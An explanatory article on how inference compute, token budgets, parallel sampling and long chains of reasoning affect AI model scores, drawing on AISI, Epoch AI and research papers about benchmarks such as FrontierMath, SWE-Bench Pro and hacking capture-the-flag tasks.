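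These comparisons cover only how fast models write. Steinhardt warned against thinking of his future model as a sped-up human, because it would fail at some tasks that people find easy. He also guessed that it would work for only several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it.

### Equal token counts, unequal costs

Runs with the same token budget, which evaluators often use to compare models, can differ greatly in cost and duration. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens written and $0.40 per million reread from its cache. Suppose one agent rereads 9.5 million tokens and writes half a million, while another rereads five million and writes five million. Both use ten million tokens, but the first run costs about $24 and the second about $202. At 50 tokens a second, the first agent spends under three hours writing and the second about 28 hours.

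OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers batch processing, for requests that can wait, at half the standard rate. Ten million output tokens from this model cost $250 in batch mode, $500 at standard speed, $1,000 in fast mode and $3,000 in Ultrafast. Anthropic says its fast mode runs the same model with no change in capability, so a test that limits only tokens should give about the same score at either speed.

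A test that limits hours rather than tokens rewards speed. In eight hours, a copy that writes 53 tokens a second can produce 1.5 million tokens, and one that writes 750 can produce 21.6 million. AISI found that a larger token budget can lengthen a model's time horizon several times over, so a faster server alone could raise the score.

An agent gains less from faster writing if it spends much of its time waiting for tools. If half of a run goes on compiling code and running tests, Amdahl's law implies that writing 2.5 times as fast makes the run finish only 1.4 times as fast, and writing eight times as fast makes it finish 1.8 times as fast.

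For $1,000, an evaluator can buy ten million output tokens from one copy of GPT-6 Astra in fast mode, or ten million from each of two copies at standard speed. The two copies produce twice as much text, but the fast copy can finish a purely serial task up to 2.5 times as quickly.

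## When does one long line of reasoning beat many short ones?

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Each attempt fails 95% of the time, so the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At least one of them succeeds 64% of the time. For a success rate p and k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, it takes 59 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. At p = 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. When a task requires every step to be right, p falls very fast as the number of steps grows. The model that gets each of 1,000 steps right 99% of the time would need about 69,000 attempts for the same 95% chance. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would need seven.

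These figures assume that the attempts fail independently and that someone can recognize a correct answer. Neither assumption holds reliably for language models.

### Attempts that fail together

Two models with the same 5% average can benefit very differently from repeated attempts. If a model solves every problem 5% of the time, 20 attempts per problem raise its score from 5% to 64%. If it solves one problem in ten half the time and never solves the rest, its average is also 5%, but more attempts can't raise its score above 10%.

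Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But if every problem had offered the same 15.9% chance, 20 attempts would have solved 97%. The share solved often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling added a similar number of problems. Once the easy problems are solved, each new solution often takes exponentially more computation, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

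Also in 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Snell, Lee and colleagues, found that the best way to use extra computation on an answer depends on how hard the problem is. Choosing the method to suit each problem was more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and keeping the best. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation could help it beat a model 14 times its size when both used the same total computation.

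Repeated mistakes do the most damage when the attempts vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, says that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more than half the time. On a question with two possible answers, 15 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict 79% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only 21% of the time. When the voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, N votes are worth fewer independent ones:

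effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, which count as 2.6 independent votes. More attempts can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case.

The correlation can be much higher than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two runs of the same model on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. At that correlation, thirty runs are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Mixing models helps a little, but the errors of two different models still had a correlation of 0.59, so even a very large panel is equivalent to at most 1.7 independent estimates.

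The formula describes how much a vote varies, which differs from how often it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if shared mistakes never make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, a majority vote with enough voters still finds the truth, though more slowly. When they do, extra voters make the wrong verdict more lopsided. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a clear example. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

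### Picking out the right answer

The success rate of a set of attempts is the chance that at least one is right, multiplied by the chance of choosing a right one when there is one. More attempts raise only the first factor.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, tested a model with seven billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. One attempt was right 45.5% of the time, and at least one of five was right 59.7% of the time. A majority vote among the five raised accuracy to 49.7%, less than a third of the possible gain. A small model trained to read all five attempts and then write an answer scored 56.1%.

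Making several attempts can work worse than making one if the method for choosing among them is poor. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap models the same 100 programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the models solved 419 of the 500 cases. When each model made three attempts and then chose the best itself, they solved only 376. Some of the losses came from judging steps that returned no usable choice, and keeping the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. Running each program on the problem's example inputs and keeping the one that passed the most solved 453 and cost 12% to 49% less.

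Checkers also let some wrong answers through. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, and the model is right 5% of the time. Only 51% of the accepted answers are then correct. Extra attempts don't raise this share, since they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Repeated sampling therefore works best for formal proofs and for programs with thorough tests. In the Fermat project, Lean could reject almost any faulty proof, so a failed attempt used tokens but did not add an error to the result.

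Voting needs no checker but takes a lot of compute. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that raising Qwen3-8B's score from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a hard high-school mathematics contest, took 511 extra attempts per question and 100 million extra tokens. They also tried counting only the attempts in which the model assigned high probabilities to its own words. For GPT-OSS-120B, a single attempt scored 91.8%, a vote among 512 scored 97.0%, and a vote among the 10% with the most confident endings scored 99.9%. On another contest, though, the same filter lowered the score from 92.9% to 88.9%.

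### Problems that have to be done in order

Even with a perfect checker, extra attempts don't help if none can get far enough to reach the answer. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, distinguishes problems that parallel computers can solve much faster from those that seem to need a long chain of steps.

The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve much faster, in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log n. The number of processors may itself grow as a power of n. Adding up a list of numbers is in NC, because the processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million numbers.

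Every problem in NC is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but no one has proved it. The best candidates are the *P-complete* problems. A parallel computer can quickly translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for everything in P.

Many P-complete problems involve cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In one called Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbors. Processors can update a whole row at once, but nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row without computing the rows before it.

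Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, applied this to machine learning. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC (they use a definition based on circuits, which gives the same class). They hypothesize that for many important tasks, including reasoning and decision-making, progress requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, even if the total work is the same.

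A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. Earlier theoretical work showed that a single pass through it therefore cannot solve general instances of an inherently serial problem if NC ≠ P, as conjectured. A chain of thought gets around this limit, but running a thousand copies in parallel does not.

The hypothesis has important limits, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It concerns the hardest instances of a problem, and the ones that come up in practice may have shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be good enough and need far fewer steps. For problems harder than anything in P, the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than its order. The theory also describes only how difficulty grows with size, so a developer can't use it to work out whether a particular theorem needs a chain of a thousand tokens or a million.

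### One long chain against exponentially many short ones

Independent attempts can fail even on problems that are in NC. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Let Me Think!* with a task about networks. The model reads a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape. It has to say which of two destinations, one in each network, can be reached from a starting point. Guessing is right half the time.

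Suppose the connections between some points are 4–8, 5–9, 7–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 9–1, and the question is whether point 7 connects to 8 or to 3. You can find out by looking up 7 to find 2, then 2 to find 4, then 4 to find 8. Each lookup depends on the one before. A copy that has to stop after the first lookup has found only that 7 leads to 2, which doesn't help it choose between 8 and 3, so a thousand such copies would split their votes about evenly.

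The researchers proved a version of this for two separate paths of any length, treating each reasoning step as a lookup of one point's neighbors. For paths of length 100, a chain of 99 lookups always gives the right answer, while a chain of 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time.

In networks with junctions, the exponential gap arises because a short attempt has to guess correctly at every junction. In one experiment, each network had five stages in a row, and each stage had a three-step route to the next junction, a five-step route and a three-step dead end. A searcher without a map has three choices at the start and four at each later junction, since the unused route back is also open. The chance of taking the shortest way throughout is 1/3 × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 768, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 2,300 attempts. A searcher who can turn back and try again will always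 arrive, after visiting at most 51 points instead of the 16 on the shortest route. One chain about three times as long can therefore replace thousands of short ones, and each extra stage multiplies the number of short attempts needed by four.

The researchers saw this in small language models they trained from scratch. On five-stage networks, a model trained on examples of shortest routes found a valid route 0% of the time, while one trained on full searches, including wrong turns, found one every time. When the researchers sampled many answers from the short-chain models on three-stage networks, the success rate followed the pass@k formula, with p as tiny as it would be if the models chose randomly at each junction.

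Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on smaller networks. They did no better than guessing until their chains reached roughly a thousand tokens, and voting helped only after that. Once the chains were long enough, adding attempts was a more efficient way to improve than lengthening the chains.

The theory assumes that a model can do only about one lookup per step. This fits the experiments, but nobody has proved it. The result also applies only to copies that cannot communicate. If each point has its own processor and the processors can communicate, a route of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds. Each processor starts with a list of its point's direct neighbors. In each round, it adds the lists held by the processors of all the points on its own list, which doubles the distance the list covers. A team of agents that shares its findings could in principle do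 the same, but it would need a great deal of communication.

### Comparisons at equal token cost

The network task was designed to favor long chains. Several groups have compared long chains with many short attempts on other tasks, using the same number of tokens for both.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on keeping a running total. The model saw a list of common words, each with a number, then received a few of the words at a time and added their numbers to the total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers compared written reasoning from Gemma 3 12B with a majority vote over many direct answers, using the same number of tokens for each method. With two words at a time, voting was only slightly better than a single direct answer, and written reasoning was far better than both. A direct answer has to get every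 lookup and addition right in one go, and voting helps little when most of the direct answers are wrong.

The gap is much bigger for longer lists. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than about six words at a time without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length, could handle more than 100, and GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, found a similar advantage on mathematics problems. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens, up to about 4,000. At the same total number of tokens, one long chain almost always beat a majority vote among several shorter ones. Voting still improved on a single chain of the same length as each voting chain, by more than 10% in some cases, so it was useful when extra tokens were acceptable but a longer wait was not.

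Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *ParaThinker*. They tested another 1.5-billion-parameter model on four sets of mathematics problems. Raising the limit on a single chain from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens increased its average score only from 49.2% to 49.8%. Eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens each, followed by a majority vote, scored 60.4%. ParaThinker, a version trained to write several chains in parallel and then combine them into one answer, scored 63.2%. A seven-billion-parameter model gained less from the extra chains, going from 68.9% with one long chain to 77.0%.

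The table gives the smaller model's AIME 2024 scores for different total token budgets. For example, with eight chains and a total of 8,000 tokens, each chain gets 1,000.

| Chains | 8,000 tokens in total | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 23.5% | 26.1% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 29.2% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 30.2% | 38.1% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
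| 8 | 7.9% | 22.3% | 35.0% | 41.5% | 48.1% |

Eight chains did much worse than one with the smallest budget but much better with the largest. In every column, the best choice gave each chain at least 4,000 tokens.

### Why the results disagree

The main difference between these experiments is whether the short attempts were long enough to solve the problem. Gemma's direct answers left no room for reasoning, and short chains in the network task ended before they reached the destination. Sixteen thousand tokens are enough for many contest problems, so an extra chain in the ParaThinker experiment gave the model another chance to solve the problem. The chains in the L1 experiment had at most a few thousand tokens, and the ParaThinker model also did badly when its budget was split into chains that short.

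Another difference is whether the model can use a longer chain. Wen and colleagues set a limit on tokens, but a model may stop well before it. A chain that ends after 10,000 tokens uses less than a tenth of a 128,000-token allowance, while eight chains of that length use most of it. The two methods therefore had equal allowances but probably used different amounts of computation. The comparison is good evidence that this model could not benefit from a higher limit, but weaker evidence that long chains are an inefficient use of tokens.

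Wen and colleagues attribute the plateau to what they call tunnel vision, in which a bad start commits the model to a bad approach. They had the model continue failed attempts from their opening tokens, using up to 1,600. The longer the faulty opening, the less often the model recovered. Separate attempts avoid this because each one starts fresh. Sinha and colleagues found a related weakness in the running-total task, where models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier errors. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode did not have this problem, so training can at least reduce it.

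Going back over an answer can also spoil it. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the gain from revision. If a share p of the first answers is right, and revision repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones, the score changes by:

gain = (1 − p)r − pd

If revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (r) and spoils 5% of its right ones (d), it adds 7.5 points for a model that starts at 50% and subtracts 2.5 points for one that starts at 90%. In tests on tasks inside everyday apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 48.7% of tasks without reviewing its work and 34.4% when it stopped for a review after every two turns.

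Longer reasoning doesn't help a model answer a factual question if it never learned the fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 models factual questions without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini gave more wrong answers the longer it reasoned, because it attempted questions that it had declined when it reasoned less.

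The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard programming problems. Their system ran 16 parallel lines of work, each with up to 16 rounds of checking and correcting a solution. Submitting one final answer per problem, it scored as well as the underlying model would with 16 attempts and a perfect judge to pick among them. It also scored better than GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. The other comparisons used far smaller budgets, well below the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed in its hacking tests, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

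Comparing at equal token counts also leaves out time and cost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that a 32-billion-parameter model needed fewer tokens to reach a given score on mathematics problems with one long chain, but could reach it up to 1.6 times faster by voting among shorter chains. Each token in a shorter chain is also cheaper to generate, because the model has a smaller cache to reread.

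### How many steps are in a token?

All these experiments measure a chain's length in tokens, which is only a rough count of its serial steps. A model also computes in sequence while it produces each token, so it may do several steps of reasoning and write down only the last.

In theory, a transformer could do the running-total task in a single pass, however long the list of numbers. Current models fail after a few numbers, but a future model might learn to do it without writing anything down. Sinha and colleagues therefore added a version in which the model multiplies a series of 2 × 2 matrices, which computer scientists believe a transformer cannot do in a single pass if the series is long enough. None of the models they tested could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning.

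Many tokens contain no reasoning step. In the network task, the 32-billion-parameter models spent much of their first thousand tokens describing what they were going to do. A terse model could do the same search in far fewer tokens, so extra attempts would start to help much earlier. The ParaThinker model did best at small token budgets with 4,000 tokens per chain, but that doesn't tell us how long another model's chains need to be, even on the same problems.

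## How much does a measured score depend on the compute budget?

Most of the comparisons between long and short chains of reasoning used small models and modest budgets. AISI has tested leading models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On one benchmark their scores stopped rising within the first 16,000 tokens, and on another every model's score was still rising at 50 million.

### What AISI tested

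*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks from five benchmarks. The models could use a computer on three of these: TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks from real software projects) and FrontierMath (12 very hard mathematics problems). The other two only required answering questions: Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert-level questions from many subjects) and HealthBench (100 medical conversations, with replies graded by a language model against doctors' checklists).

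The researchers also reused AISI's data on hacking. Ten models had attempted 71 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, or 50 to 100 million for the hacking tasks. The limit covered everything the model read and wrote. Compaction began when the running text passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers.

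On the five main benchmarks, every model did five runs of each task with feedback and five without. In the runs with feedback, the program told the model whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other runs, the program replied only that it had saved the answer. In both conditions, a separate language model stopped the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

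### Building a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it may spend. McFadyen and colleagues didn't need a separate set of runs for each budget. They noted how many tokens each run had used when it first submitted its best answer, and gave it credit at every budget from that point on:

score(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i (either 0 or 1 on most of the benchmarks), and κᵢ is the number of tokens at which the run first reached that score. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if the run reached its final score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. If a model makes five runs at a task and three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 9 million tokens, its score is 20% at one million tokens, 40% at five million and 60% at ten million. The calculation assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit.

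To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap, and converted the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They called anything under one point a plateau. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a plateau requires the last doubling to add less than 0.3 points. This test is strict, because on a benchmark with 500 runs, two successes in that last doubling are enough for the curve to count as still rising, and on FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one is enough.

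### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table shows the six models' average score at the budget published evaluations typically allow and at AISI's cap. Some evaluations limit time or turns rather than tokens, so the researchers estimated the equivalent token budget from their own runs. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
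|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is large for a budget increase of only about a third, though it looks small on its own, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The effect is easy to see from a lower starting budget. AISI reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

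On HealthBench, all six models reached their plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a single score describes each of them well enough. METR (2026) argues more generally that a raw score is fine when it hardly depends on spending, and that other benchmarks need a metric that accounts for spending.

Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept giving the same answer. So did 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath, but only 66% on TerminalBench, where many runs did use up their tokens. A flat curve therefore doesn't mean that the models used ten million tokens without improving. Most ran out of new answers long before they reached that cap, and a different set-up might have kept them searching.

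Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the extra budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it didn't. Few people with an expert question have a program that can check the answer, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use. Even that figure is generous, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was right, even one the model later abandoned. This scoring rule also means the curves can never fall as the budget grows. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change.

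The gains also varied widely between models. The researchers report average gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Readers comparing published scores would want to know the compute budget for each, but sources often don't report it. Of the 61 papers, model cards, leaderboards and announcements that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

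### Why the curves rise so smoothly

On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Single runs averaged around $10 at the 50-million limit and never reached $60, but the cost adds up over many tasks and repeated runs.

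Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at tasks one by one in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* and found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies fairly little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success therefore stays near zero until the budget approaches that number, then climbs quickly to its maximum. The overall score still rises smoothly with each doubling of the budget because different tasks need very different numbers of tokens, so each doubling brings a few more of them within range.

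### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one never solves, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured all three. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Reliability* is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens a typical successful run uses.

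Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The newest model's chance of being able to solve a task of average difficulty was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's on the hacking puzzles, but only 3.5 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency gains were less consistent. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a hacking puzzle, half as many on HealthBench and four fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Each model's average covers only the tasks it can solve, so a newer model's average includes harder tasks that may need more tokens. On the 27 hacking puzzles that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as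 the oldest.

Most of the progress shows up at large budgets, so a test with a small budget will miss part of it. Newer models also gained more points from each tenfold increase in tokens on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little or no more on the other three benchmarks. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

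*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time. But it reports that performance eventually levels off for models of every period, with no consistent trend in the gain per token. It estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

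### One deep run or ten shallow ones

Ten runs of one million tokens use as much compute as one run of ten million. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two using existing runs. They cut each run off at a tenth of the budget and checked whether at least one of ten had solved the task by then (pass@10). The table gives the averages at each benchmark's cap and the total budget at which splitting starts to outperform a single run.

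| Benchmark | One deep run | Ten shallow runs | Gain (points) | Total tokens at which splitting starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

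On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shallow runs beat one deep run once each shallow run has about 22,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, each shallow run needs two to three million tokens, because a model has to read the code, make a change and test it before it has anything to submit.

Whether it helps to split a token budget across several runs depends on how the chance of success changes during a run. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of finding the answer in each million tokens, however many it has already used. One run of ten million tokens fails 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Ten runs of one million tokens have the same 35% chance of all failing, so it makes no difference how the tokens are divided. One long run is better if the chance starts low and rises as the work builds up, while ten short runs are better if the chance falls over time, for instance because the model has settled on a wrong idea.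 Jorgensen and colleagues found that agent tasks tend to be the kind where the chance rises. If a task always takes around 20 million tokens, ten runs of two million will all fail.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the compute budget across several runs. Among the 15 pairs of the six models, the newer model gained less in 13 pairs on TerminalBench and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro, though the SWE-Bench Pro result could easily be chance. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower on FrontierMath with ten shallow runs than with one deep run, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Newer models might gain less partly because they already solve most tasks in one run, which leaves less room to improve. But that can't explain why some scored lower after splitting, so these models do seem to make better use of a long run.

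Several features of the test make splitting the compute budget across several runs look better than it would be in practice. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, and a patient asking a medical question can't tell which of ten replies is best. The experiment also covered only one simple agent program, which had no way to decide partway through whether to continue a run or start another.

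Grading errors may also explain part of the HealthBench gain. The benchmark gives partial credit, so the researchers counted any score above 0.38, the median, as a success. The scores came from a language model, and they differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel because they are about as often too high as too low. They do cancel in an average, but pass@10 counts the best of ten runs, which favors answers graded too high. Such errors alone would lift an answer worth 0.20 above 0.38 about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors cluster on particular questions, so the real effect is smaller. The grader was much more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted only one of 2,186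 wrong answers.

FrontierMath has too few tasks for its gain of 2.8 points to mean much. Six models and 12 tasks make 72 model-task pairs, and the gain corresponds to two of them. The problem set is also public, so some of the problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

### Time horizons under a token cap

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon of leading models on AISI's hacking puzzles had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knew that this limit understated what the models could do. It kept the limit so that results would stay comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeeded too often for the horizon to be calculated.

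AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens as well. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. It also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year, while a horizon on a 60% steeper trend doubles every 2.9 months and grows about seventeenfold.

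The 14-hour figure is rough. When AISI published the 4.7-month estimate, its longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. A horizon longer than any task in the test depends on the shape of the fitted curve. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, AISI used experts' time estimates instead of timing anyone.

A token cap matters so much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles. This minimum grew as a power of the time the task takes a skilled human, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because the pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, it probably reflects how much work a task involves, and wasteful agents can't explain all of it.

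A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. If a one-hour task takes two million tokens and token use grows in proportion to human time, a cap of 2.5 million would stop every run on a task longer than 75 minutes, however capable the model, while a cap of 50 million would allow tasks of up to 25 hours. AISI gives the example of The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

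The relationship between task length and tokens needed is loose, though. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six of the longest hacking puzzles on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. By AISI's rule of thumb, an hour of human work takes millions of tokens and a week takes billions. If an hour takes two million and tokens grow in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), a 40-hour week would take only 80 million. Estimates for long tasks are much less certain than those for short ones, and AISI has so far tested the relationship only in hacking and software.

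### Tasks with budgets in the billions

Most software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 of computation per task. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, tests what happens when a model can spend far more. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing the original code, and its version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests, some of them hidden. The 25 programs include bioinformatics tools, interpreters and cryptography software.

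Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. If the model spent money at a steady rate, a $10 limit would have stopped it after about 34 minutes, and the run would have counted as a failure.

The largest runs are much longer. One cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. The public leaderboard now limits each attempt to ten billion tokens and seven days, so it would cut off a run that long.

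Even with these budgets, every model failed on the most complex programs, and the top scorer, Opus 4.7, reached 56%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Models may also have memorized some of the original programs in training, since the programs are public. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. It considers memorization unlikely to explain most of the results but can't rule out some effect.

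### A success curve for one open problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which it grows considerably faster. After mathematicians checked the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of compute.

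Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* cites an OpenAI chart in which the model succeeded only about half the time even at the largest compute budget, so a single attempt could easily miss a result that a second would find. The success rates in the chart are probably higher than they would be for a typical open problem, because OpenAI measured them on a problem it already knew its model could solve.

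*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) compares longer reasoning with repeated attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 19%, so doubling the length of the reasoning is a better use of tokens if it raises the success rate above 19%. Rybin found that the success rate rose faster with longer reasoning than with extra attempts, though the data cover only one problem. This fits AISI's finding that the newest models often did at least as well on FrontierMath with one deep run as with multiple attempts.

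Long reasoning was also cheap in this case. OpenAI released a summary of the model's chain of thought that is about 120 pages long. Rybin guesses that the full text was 20 times longer, or one to two million tokens, which would cost at most about $100. That estimate covers one successful run and excludes any failed ones.

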